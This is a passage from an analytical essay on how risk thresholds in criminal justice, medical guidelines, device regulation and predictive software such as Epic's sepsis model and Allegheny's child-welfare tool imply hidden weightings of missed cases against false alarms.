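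Their choices still imply a ratio. If one county requires weekly meetings once the risk of missing court reaches 20%, and its neighbour waits until 35%, the first is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, and the second as about 1.9 times as bad. The same defendant could get different conditions in each. Voters can see that the difference comes from the counties' tables and not from the tool, but not how much of it reflects values and how much reflects a shortage of officers. Philadelphia's figure of 2.6 had the same problem.

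### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates how providers set thresholds but does not prescribe the thresholds themselves. It classes many systems as high-risk, including some that police use to assess whether a person will offend again. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their use, and providers must state in the instructions what the accuracy is and how it was measured. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the intended purpose.

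The Act doesn't set a minimum sensitivity, a maximum rate of false alarms or a cost ratio. Its closest provision requires providers to record in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise and any trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's requirements. A regulator could use this to ask why a provider chose a particular threshold. But the documentation goes to the authorities, not the public, and a provider might describe a trade-off without saying how bad it considers each error.

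An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Whether a law should fix the number

The best argument for a fixed legal threshold is equal treatment. Two men with the same record get the same score, whereas one Virginia evaluator reached a given conclusion in 28% of cases and another reached it in 75%. Differences between the cases may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. A published score also gives notice, because a prisoner's lawyer can check the sum. That helps much less if a court won't correct an honest mistake, as happened to Giddens.

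Elected legislators also have a better claim than psychologists to decide how much risk justifies holding someone who has served his sentence, because that is a question of values. JLARC itself said that policymakers must weigh public safety against liberty. But when legislators voted for a score, it stood for a risk of about 32%. Officials went on applying the same score after the estimate had dropped to 17%, so keeping the number fixed didn't preserve the legislators' decision.

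A law could avoid this by fixing the risk and letting an agency convert it into a score. If Virginia's statute had set the threshold at a 30% risk of reoffending within five years, which treats a missed case as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, the qualifying score would have been five on the original Static-99, eight with the updated estimates and nine on the Static-99R. Legislators would have kept the value judgement and left the measurement to scientists. The tool's developers would still have some power, since their estimates depend on which groups of past offenders they study, and JLARC found that the developers had given mixed advice about when to switch versions. An agency would therefore need to justify each conversion publicly.

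JLARC recommended something close to this. Under its proposal, the agencies would tell legislators which tool and score they were using and the estimated risk of reoffending at that score. The reporting duty legislators adopted in 2018 covers the tool, the criteria and the numbers of men screened and referred, but not the estimated risk.

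## Thresholds set by medical guidelines and device regulators

Virginia's legislators set their threshold as a score, and the score's meaning changed when scientists revised the risk estimates behind it. Medical guidelines usually set a level of risk instead, so a patient qualifies for a test or a drug when their estimated risk reaches, say, 3%. Regulators of medical devices may require a minimum sensitivity and specificity. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes accuracy targets for tuberculosis tests, but advises each programme to choose its own threshold for software that reads chest X-rays.

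### Three per cent for suspected cancer

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. Its 2015 guideline on suspected cancer lists the symptoms that justify an urgent referral or scan for patients who see a family doctor (GP). As a rule, GPs should act when at least 3% of people with those symptoms have cancer, a share called the positive predictive value.

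The positive predictive value works as a threshold here because NICE applies it to each combination of symptoms separately. A 3% threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as referring a patient who doesn't have one. The share of referred patients who have cancer is higher than 3%, because many of the qualifying combinations carry a higher risk.

The committee wanted a figure below 5% so that doctors would find more cancers. It then considered the financial cost and clinical downsides of referring more people and agreed on 3%. This raised the implied ratio from 19:1 to 32:1. The committee gave no weights that would lead to 3% rather than 2% or 4%. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* later described the threshold as a consensus and the approach as pragmatic.

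The previous guideline had no single threshold, although Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported the draft as a cut from 5% to 3%. The earlier recommendations were based on a wide range of risks, few of them below 5%, so the new rule also replaced many implied ratios with one.

A critic in Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* objected that the panel gave no cogent argument for applying the 3% threshold to simple combinations of symptoms instead of using a more sophisticated risk assessment. The criticism is fair, because a combination with an average risk of 2.5% might include some people at 6% and others at 1%, and the rule would refer none of them. NICE's partial answer is that, among the risk factors in its evidence, only age and smoking significantly changed how well symptoms predicted cancer.

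Capacity doesn't explain why the committee stopped at 3%. In the 2016 records of about 150,000 English patients, 8,576 had symptoms or test results that met the 3% threshold for one of 11 cancers. A 2% threshold, which implies a ratio of 49:1, would have added only 8% to that number. A 1% threshold would have more than doubled it.

NICE's exceptions to the 3% rule fit the consequences of errors better than the 3% figure itself does. NICE didn't apply the rule to tests that GPs can order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, where a false alarm usually has milder consequences. It also accepted lower risks for children, who have more years of life to lose, but it set no explicit figure for them, so nobody can calculate the ratio at which it weighed missed cases against false alarms.

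### Where the statin thresholds came from

Statins lower cholesterol and so prevent some heart attacks and strokes. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the current American thresholds, which use a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Doctors may prescribe a statin from 3% after discussing it with the patient. They should recommend one from 5% and use a high dose from 10%.

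The panel behind *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal, 2026) gave an unusually clear reason for starting at 3%. Statins cause some cases of diabetes, so the panel looked for the risk at which a statin prevents as many heart attacks and strokes as it causes cases of diabetes. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket edition, gives the figures. A moderate dose prevents 35% of heart attacks and strokes and causes one case of diabetes for every 100 people who take it for ten years. If r is the ten-year risk without treatment, the two effects are equal when:

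0.35 × r = 0.01, so r = 2.9%

This is the formula t = H / (H + B) with a harm of 0.01 and a benefit of 0.34, which gives a cost ratio of 34:1. The calculation counts a heart attack and a case of diabetes as equally bad. The ratio is still high because a statin is far more likely to prevent a heart attack in someone who would have had one than to cause diabetes.

The panel acknowledged that a heart attack and a diabetes diagnosis aren't equally severe, and noted that people who develop diabetes on statins almost always had prediabetes already. If a heart attack is three times as bad as such a diagnosis, the threshold falls from 3% to about 1%. The calculation also leaves out muscle pain, the nuisance of a daily pill and the price, all of which would raise the threshold. The 3% figure is based on evidence about harm, but it is right only if the difference in severity and these omitted burdens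 roughly cancel out.

According to Guideline Central, a high dose prevents 45% of events and causes one case of diabetes per 33 people, so the same method gives a threshold of about 7%. But this compares a high dose with no statin, and a patient at 7% risk could take a moderate dose instead. Moving from a moderate to a high dose prevents another 10% of events and causes about two more cases of diabetes per 100 people. The number of events prevented equals the number of diabetes cases added only at a risk of about 20%. By recommending high doses from 10%, the guideline implies that a heart attack or stroke is about twice as bad as a case of diabetes, whereas its 3% threshold implies that they are about equally bad.

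### When the calculator changes

Precedent also influenced the American figures. The 2013 panel found a net benefit at a 3% risk but set its threshold at 5% because it suspected that its calculator overstated risk. The new calculator, PREVENT, gives estimates 40% to 50% lower for the same patient. Before adopting 3%, the 2026 panel compared how many people each calculator would identify among adults whose eligibility depended on their calculated risk. The old calculator identified 26 million at 5%, and PREVENT identified 25 million at 3%.

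Raising a threshold to compensate for a calculator that overstates risk can work well. Dominitz and Manski studied how much a population could lose, in the worst case, when doctors rely on a flawed prediction model. In their simulations, this loss was often close to zero when the threshold suited the model and risk was known never to fall as the measured factor rose. But a threshold chosen for one model may not suit its replacement.

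If PREVENT is right, the new rule for recommending a statin gives missed cases slightly less weight than the old one did, even though the threshold fell from 7.5% to 5%. The new threshold treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The old threshold appears to imply a ratio of only 12:1, but a patient at 7.5% on the old calculator would score only about 3.8% to 4.5% on PREVENT, which implies a ratio between 21:1 and 26:1.

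*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used a national health survey to estimate the effects of the new calculator, PREVENT, and the lower threshold. The calculator alone would have removed 10.4 million people from the group taking statins or advised to take them. Lowering the threshold would have restored 7.4 million, for a net fall of 3.0 million. The share of Black adults who were in this group would have fallen by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for adults overall, probably because the old calculator used race and PREVENT doesn't.

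By contrast, the weaker recommendation, under which a statin is "reasonable", added 20.8 million people, mainly because it now covers adults aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10%. Estimates of this increase published by the American College of Cardiology are higher, at 21.5 million in *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) and nearly 25 million in *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026).

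The thirty-year rule changes what counts as a case. A 45-year-old who will have a heart attack at 65 is a negative over ten years and a positive over thirty. The panel argued that ten years is too short for a disease that develops over decades, which is a good reason to use a longer period. But the comparison with diabetes covers only ten years of treatment, so it can't justify the 10% figure.

In Britain, NICE lowered its threshold for offering statins from a 20% ten-year risk to 10% in 2014, after statins had become much cheaper. NICE's *More people could benefit from statins to reduce risk of heart attacks* (2023) kept 10% as the level at which doctors should offer a statin but let them consider one below it. NICE's *Resource impact report for May 2023 update* (2023) tells doctors not to rule out a statin just because the score is under 10%. This applies to patients who want a statin and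 those whose score may underestimate their risk.

According to NICE estimates reported by Pulse, about 20 of every 1,000 people who take a statin avoid heart disease or a stroke if their risk is 5%, 40 if it is 10% and 70 if it is 20%. Doctors therefore treat about 50 people at 5% risk, or 25 at 10% risk, for each person who avoids heart disease or a stroke.

The British 10% threshold implies that a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the American 5% implies 19 times. The real difference is smaller, because the British calculator, QRISK3, also counts angina and mini-strokes among the events it predicts, so it tends to give the same patient a higher risk. QRISK3 also includes severe mental illness and regular steroid use as risk factors, which its predecessor didn't. NICE expected this change to lead to more people with those risk factors being considered for statins.

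### A breast-cancer threshold from a trial's entry rule

The American threshold for preventive breast-cancer drugs is a 1.66% risk of developing the disease within five years, or odds of about 59:1 against. Some sources round the risk up to 1.67% or 1.7%. The threshold began as an entry rule for a clinical trial, and Dominitz and Manski found no stated rationale for it.

In 1992, American researchers began a trial of tamoxifen, a drug that blocks oestrogen. *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer* (1998) reports that they enrolled 13,388 women who were 60 or older, had a predicted five-year breast cancer risk of at least 1.66%, or had a history of lobular carcinoma in situ (abnormal breast cells). Pharmacist's Letter's *a stronger push to offer drug therapy for primary prevention* notes that 1.66% is about the risk of an average woman over 60, so the threshold seems to have admitted younger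 women whose risk matched that of the older ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then approved tamoxifen for women aged 35 or older with a risk of at least 1.67%. *Estimates of the number of US women who could benefit from tamoxifen* points out that the drug does more harm than good for some of these women. Following the trial's entry rule is reasonable because regulators have the best evidence about women like those who took part. But a trial can show that a drug helps its participants on average without showing that it helps those at the lowest risk.

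The harms depend heavily on age. The table shows estimates for two groups of women with almost exactly the threshold risk.

| Per 1,000 women taking tamoxifen for five years | Age 45, family history | Age 75, no family history |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted five-year risk of breast cancer | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Invasive breast cancers prevented | 8 | 8 |
| Hip fractures prevented | Fewer than 1 | 15 |
| Cancers of the womb lining caused | 1–2 | 22 |
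| Strokes caused | 1 | 20 |
| Blood clots in the lungs caused | 1–2 | 18 |

The 45-year-olds probably gain from the drug, while most of the 75-year-olds would be better off without it, so no single breast-cancer risk threshold can be right for both groups.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, weighed these harms directly in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2019). It said there is no single cutoff for all women, but those with a five-year risk of at least 3% are likely to gain more than they lose. It advised doctors to offer the drugs to these women if their risk of side effects is low. The panel did not consider financial costs.

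A 3% threshold implies a ratio of 32:1 and flags far fewer women. *Breast cancer risk level and prediction of tumor aggressiveness* found that a 1.67% threshold flagged 31% of the women studied and 46% of the cancers, while a 3% threshold flagged 6% of the women and 14% of the cancers. Raising the threshold from 1.67% to 3% would leave out a quarter of the women and about a third of the cancers. But tamoxifen prevents only about 31% of invasive breast cancers, so at most about a tenth of all the cancers would go unprevented because of the change.

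Since experts haven't settled on a threshold, Flores and colleagues compared prediction models across thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. This avoids choosing a model that performs well only at one disputed threshold. A doctor still has to decide whether to offer the drug to a woman whose risk is 2%.

### Minimum accuracy for a device

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year.

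The trial behind the decision had preset goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Among 819 people with usable results, the device flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87.4% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5% specificity).

These minimums don't determine a cost ratio, because many settings of the same software could meet both. Suppose a cautious setting has 95% sensitivity and 83% specificity, while a selective one has 86% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The table shows their errors among 10,000 patients.

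| Base rate | Setting | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Selective | 280 | 560 |
| 20% | Cautious | 100 | 1,360 |
| 5% | Selective | 70 | 665 |
| 5% | Cautious | 25 | 1,615 |

At a base rate of 20%, the cautious setting avoids 180 misses but adds 800 false positives, or 4.4 for each miss avoided. At 5%, it avoids 45 misses but adds 950 false positives, or 21 for each miss avoided. A clinic that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false positive should choose the cautious setting in the first population and the selective one in the second, although both settings pass in both populations.

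A minimum can also exclude the best option. A third setting with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity would fail the minimum. Among 10,000 people with a base rate of 5%, it would miss 80 cases and raise 95 false positives. If each missed case counts as much as ten false positives, its weighted error total would be 895, compared with 1,365 for the selective setting and 1,865 for the cautious one.

The FDA still has reasons to set minimums. It can't know the base rate at every clinic, and a minimum sensitivity protects patients from a device that looks accurate because it rarely flags anyone. A minimum is therefore a reasonable test of whether a product is good enough to sell, but it doesn't determine which threshold a clinic should use.

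The federal rule that now covers retinal diagnostic software sets no numerical minimum for performance. Manufacturers must test the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values of each result the device reports, under the conditions in which clinics will use it. A newer product can usually enter the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already authorised, so an earlier device's performance becomes a benchmark. Like the EU AI Act, the rule requires manufacturers to measure errors but not to state how bad each kind of error is.

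### Tuberculosis targets and local thresholds

A triage test for tuberculosis picks out people who need a more expensive laboratory test, usually of their sputum. In 2014, the WHO published targets for such tests of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and ideally 95% and 80%.

When a test exactly meets the minimum, the number of laboratory tests needed per case found depends on how common tuberculosis is among the people screened. Among 10,000 clinic patients of whom 10% have the disease, it would find 900 cases and 3,600 people would need laboratory tests, or 4 for each case found. In a community where 1% have it, screening 10,000 people would find 90 cases and 3,060 would need laboratory tests, or 34 for each case found. A programme that could afford 4 laboratory tests per case might not be able to afford 34.

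A 2021 WHO recommendation allows tuberculosis screening programmes to use software instead of human readers to interpret chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The software gives each image a score, and people who score above a threshold are sent for a laboratory test. The WHO didn't set one threshold for all users, but it published a toolkit to help programmes choose their own. A programme runs the software on X-rays of local people, compares the scores with laboratory results, and works out how many cases it would find and how many tests it would need at each threshold. Some people with low scores must also have the laboratory test, or the programme won't learn how many cases it misses.

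Local data are necessary because the score is not a calibrated probability. Suppose that 8% of people who score 50 in one district have tuberculosis. In another district, many people have lung scars from past infections, and only 2% of those who score 50 have the disease. A threshold of 50 would imply a cost ratio of 11.5:1 in the first district and 49:1 in the second.

Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested five products on about 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five were less accurate for older people and for people who had previously had tuberculosis. In 2022, Qin and colleagues compared older and newer versions of two products. The newer versions met the WHO's targets and the older ones didn't, but the researchers warned that the neural networks can differ significantly between versions and advised programmes to check each new version on local data.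 A programme that installs an update and keeps its old threshold may change its balance between false alarms and missed cases without noticing, even if the software has improved.

### How much to leave to doctors and patients

Uniform rules reduce arbitrary differences between doctors. NICE adopted its 3% rule partly because referral and testing for cancer varied considerably, and differences between patients couldn't fully explain the variation. A GP can also follow a fixed list of symptoms more easily than weigh harms in every appointment.

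But patients weigh the two errors very differently, and both the British and the American statin guidelines allow for this. Many women seem to disagree with the official threshold for preventive breast-cancer drugs. The USPSTF cites an analysis in which only 16.3% of women at increased risk took the drugs, and several small studies in which even well-informed women showed little interest and worried mainly about side effects.

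Cancer referrals and tuberculosis tests use capacity that other patients need, so a health service has more reason to set the threshold. The WHO's approach lets a programme adapt to its budget, but a patient in a poor district may go untested at a level of risk that would lead to a test elsewhere. A common target for sensitivity makes that difference visible while allowing for differences between districts' laboratories.

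Discretion can also widen inequalities. Diao and colleagues note that Black and Hispanic adults in America are already less likely than White adults at the same risk to receive the statins that guidelines recommend. If a prescription depends on a long discussion, patients with less access to a doctor may again miss out on treatment.

Publishing the calculation behind a threshold lets a doctor change the weights without discarding the evidence. In the American statin calculation, the harm of treatment is a 1% chance of diabetes. If a patient dislikes taking a daily pill for ten years as much as an extra 2% chance of diabetes, the total harm is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.03 / 0.35, or about 9%. If another patient doesn't mind the pill and considers a stroke three times as bad as diabetes, the threshold is about 1%.

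## Thresholds that came with the software or the product

The American statin guideline includes a calculation that a doctor can redo with different weights. A default threshold comes with no such calculation, because nobody chose it for that particular use, but it still implies a relative weight for false alarms and missed cases.

### What statistical habits imply

The usual 50% threshold treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad only if training weights every case equally and the model's probabilities are calibrated.

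In *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, Dehghani, Norouzi and colleagues (2026) used this threshold to identify wound infections that resist methicillin and related antibiotics. A miss can leave a patient on a drug that doesn't work, while a false alarm can lead a doctor to needlessly prescribe a more toxic and expensive one. The researchers called 50% a "neutral" reference point, but acknowledged that it weights the two errors equally.

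The choice of threshold happened to matter little in their 36 confirmed infections, because no case had a predicted probability between 29% and 54%. Any threshold in that range would have flagged the same 12 patients. Thresholds in that range are appropriate if a missed case is about 0.9 to 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A 20% threshold, which is appropriate if a missed case is four times as bad, would have added four false alarms and still not caught the one missed case, because the DNA test hadn't detected the bacterium.

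Another habit is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This looks even-handed because a percentage point of each counts the same. But among 1,000 people with a base rate of 1%, there are 10 true cases and 990 others. Catching one more true case raises sensitivity by 1/10, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by only 1/990. One miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms. At a base rate of 20%, there are 200 true cases and 800 others, so the ratio is 4:1. If b is the base rate, the general result is:

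R = (1 − b) / b, so t = 1 / (1 + R) = b

Maximizing Youden's index puts the threshold at the base rate. The rarer the disease, the more weight this gives a missed case relative to a false alarm, even though rarity doesn't affect how much a missed case harms the patient.

In a Canadian heart study, the threshold implied a weighting of errors far from the researchers' own view. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) predicted which patients would have an invasive test of their heart arteries within 90 days of a CT scan, so that some might skip the scan and go straight to the invasive test. In Calgary, 13.2% of 8,823 patients had the invasive test, and the Youden threshold was 13.4%, which implies that a missed case is about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

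Yet the researchers consider a false alarm the worse error here. A missed patient has the scan first, as happens now, while a false alarm sends someone for an invasive procedure they would not otherwise have had. They conclude that the relevant thresholds are above about 50%, and only eight Calgary patients had a predicted probability that high. At the Youden threshold, the simpler of their two models flagged about 3,500 patients, of whom about 2,700 were false alarms. The researchers don't recommend choosing patients for the procedure this way, but they call the Youden thresholds "optimal". In Ottawa, where 3.0% of patients had the invasive procedure, a calibrated model would have a Youden threshold of about 3%, which treats one missed case as being as bad as about 32 false alarms, although the procedure is no safer there.

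The "balanced" option for class weights in the popular software library scikit-learn leads to the same ratio. It gives true cases and non-cases the same total weight in training, so at a base rate of 1%, each true case counts as much as 99 non-cases. This inflates the model's scores, so that a person with a 1% risk gets a score of 50%. A 50% threshold on these scores is therefore a 1% threshold on the real risk.

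Chunta and colleagues avoided class weights because weighting overstates risk. Dehghani and colleagues used them but then recalibrated the scores, which largely cancels the weighting. With 11 resistant infections and 25 others, balanced weights alone would have made a missed resistant infection count about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm, and recalibration brought that ratio back to about 1:1. A reader couldn't tell from the 50% threshold alone which ratio applied.

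The F1 score, another common measure, combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 is the same whether a model correctly clears 900 healthy people or 900,000. It also leaves out how much harm each error does. It counts both errors equally, but the threshold with the highest F1 is usually below 50%. Flagging one more person with risk p adds 2p to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold is half the model's highest F1. If the highest F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40%, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a weaker model reaches only 0.2, the threshold is 10% and a miss is treated as 9 times as bad. The ratio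 depends on how good the model is, not on the harm of a miss.

The earlier example of 1,000 people, with 100 at 30% risk, 300 at 8% and 600 at 1%, shows how much the choice of habit can matter.

| Habit | Threshold | Implied cost ratio | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold on calibrated scores | 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| Highest F1 | 19% | 4.3:1 | 100 |
| Highest Youden's index, or balanced weights with a 50% threshold | 6% | 15.7:1 | 400 |

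### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. It doesn't set a threshold, but researchers often use it to choose between models, and that choice can also involve a hidden weighting of false alarms against missed cases.

In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated model depends on the average cost of its errors over a range of cost ratios, assuming that users choose the best threshold for each ratio. But the model's own scores determine how much each ratio counts, as Flores and colleagues explain. In the 1,000-person example, 60% of people have a score of 1%, so 60% of the weight falls on a ratio of 99:1. Another 30% falls on 11.5:1 and 10% on 2.3:1. Suppose a second model gave 200 of the same people a 24% risk and the other 800 a 1.5% risk.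 Its AUC would put 80% of the weight on about 66:1 and 20% on about 3:1. Comparing the two AUCs therefore means weighting errors differently for each model, even though a missed case does the same harm whichever model a hospital uses.

José Hernández-Orallo, Peter Flach and Cèsar Ferri developed the main reply, which is that Hand's result depends on how users set the threshold. If a programme flags the people with the highest scores until its places run out, the AUC averages performance over every possible number of places, and it weights those numbers the same way for every model. Flores and colleagues also consider the AUC suitable when places are limited and nobody knows yet how many there will be.

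This is a good defence of using the AUC for a care-management programme or a probation department. It is much weaker for drugs such as statins, which doctors can offer to everyone whose risk is high enough. When Flores and colleagues compared four breast-cancer models, the one with the lowest expected cost at thresholds between 1.66% and 3% ranked third by AUC.

### How common these habits are

Flores and colleagues used a language model to identify the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Among papers with binary classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, reported accuracy. So did 61% at FAccT, a conference about fairness and accountability. At CHIL, which covers health, 79% reported the AUC and 34% accuracy.

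The survey shows that many researchers compare models in a way that makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. It can't show how many systems treat them that way, because it counts the measures researchers report, not the thresholds they recommend.

Medical studies often leave out the figures a hospital would need to choose a threshold. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Four studies of adult emergency patients had a high pooled AUC of 0.874, but the reviewers found incomplete reporting of calibration and of performance at particular thresholds. A hospital can't work out from an AUC how many alerts its staff would get or how many patients the model would miss.

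### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

The best-known independent test is *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers reviewed 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

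By these counts, the threshold could make sense only if a miss is between 7.3 and 17.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Among flagged patients there were 7.3 false alarms for each true case, so below that ratio the hospital would do better with no alerts at all. Among unflagged patients there were 17.4 people without sepsis for each missed case, so above that ratio it would do better to flag everyone. A hospital that simply picked a score from Epic's range would not have known these limits.

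*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. One suspected cause of this variation was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The second version outperformed the first at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

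| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | False alarms per true case flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4.0 |

All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, but the score they needed still ranged from 14 to 37, so a suggested score can't mean the same thing everywhere. If Michigan used Emory's score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

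The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a standard blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but only a small share of those remaining would be correct. The 60% figure was only a benchmark for comparing sites, so a hospital that adopted it as a target would be replacing one default with another.

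### Ranking families in Allegheny County

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which calls to its child-welfare hotline to investigate. State law already requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool matters for less serious allegations. It estimates the probability that a child will enter foster care within two years. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the predicted outcome as "harm", but the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal.

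Hotline staff see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability. The developers ranked the children in past calls by predicted risk and divided them into 20 equal bands, so a score of 20 means that a child's risk would have been in the top 5% of that group. A threshold on this score therefore covers a fixed share of the past children, however high or low their risk is. A threshold of 18, for example, covers the top 15%. Fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed from their homes.

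County officials and the developers set the first version's threshold so that about a quarter of calls fell into a "mandatory screen-in" category, which supervisors could override. They aimed to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The category included 60 of the 123 referrals involving these children, or 49%.

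This aim doesn't explain why officials stopped at a quarter, since a lower threshold would have captured more of these children. It is also weak evidence about prevention, because the death or injury happened more than 50 days after the call in only 18 of the referrals.

The threshold still implies a rough cost ratio. About 22% of mandatory calls led to foster care within two years, compared with 9% of calls in the next category down. If the threshold was between these two risk levels, failing to investigate a child who later enters foster care counted as roughly 3.5 to 10 times as bad as investigating one who doesn't. The county doesn't mention a ratio when it explains the threshold.

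The county held three open community meetings and invited more than 30 groups to them, including the American Civil Liberties Union. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) lists the outside stakeholders named in the county's evaluation of the process, including service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The list doesn't include parents the county had investigated.

### The audit and the county's reply

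The ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, examined a later version, which labels a household high risk if any child on the call scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16. The audit gives the example of a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings who score 10 and 18. The whole family counts as high risk because of the oldest child's score.

Because one child in the top 15% is enough to flag a family, this rule flags many more than 15% of families. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 39% of families with three children would have at least one child in the top 15%. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller but still large. In the county's data, the rule labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Family size doesn't explain the gap, because Black households also had higher scores on average than other households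 of the same size.

The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records. The AUC, which the developers had used to select their model, barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737. But among families with such a record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%, so the two models would send investigators to different families.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by the time they published. Youth Today reported that a county spokesman also didn't answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms. In January, before the audit appeared, the county had defended its use of disability-related data. It told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) that these data help predict whether a child will be removed from home, and that it knew of no concerns about them from earlier evaluations or community feedback.

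The county's broader defence is that staff did worse without the tool. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* quotes its director of human services, Erin Dalton, as saying that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) found that introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in decisions to investigate, and in removals after an investigation. Two of these researchers helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would help.

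Their finding is consistent with the audit, because they compared decisions made with and without the tool, while the ACLU compared the tool with other ways of building it. The county's tool could improve on unaided judgement and still flag more families than a better-chosen rule would.

### Whether users change a default

Vendors and agencies can reply that users are free to change or ignore a default. Staff in Allegheny County often ignored theirs. While the first version of the tool was in use, they investigated only 61% of the "mandatory" calls, along with 31% of those in the low-risk category. The county also changed its rules for the later version several times. The ACLU cites a study in which call screeners who departed from the tool's recommendations produced a smaller racial gap than they would have by following it strictly.

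But a supervisor who overrides one flag leaves the threshold unchanged for the next family. Overrides can also correct only the mistakes that staff see. Allegheny's staff consider every call, so they can investigate a family with a low score. A nurse who relies on Epic's sepsis alerts can limit the harm of a false alarm by dismissing it, but has no alert to override when the system misses a patient.

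There is less evidence that users change the threshold itself. Wong and colleagues don't report how many hospitals have moved away from Epic's suggested scores, but they do report that in August 2025, about three years after Epic released the better version, 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original. Cost or technical difficulty may explain some of that delay. Wong and colleagues also note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Without a test, a hospital can't know how many cases a threshold of 6 would miss, so it has little basis for choosing a different threshold.

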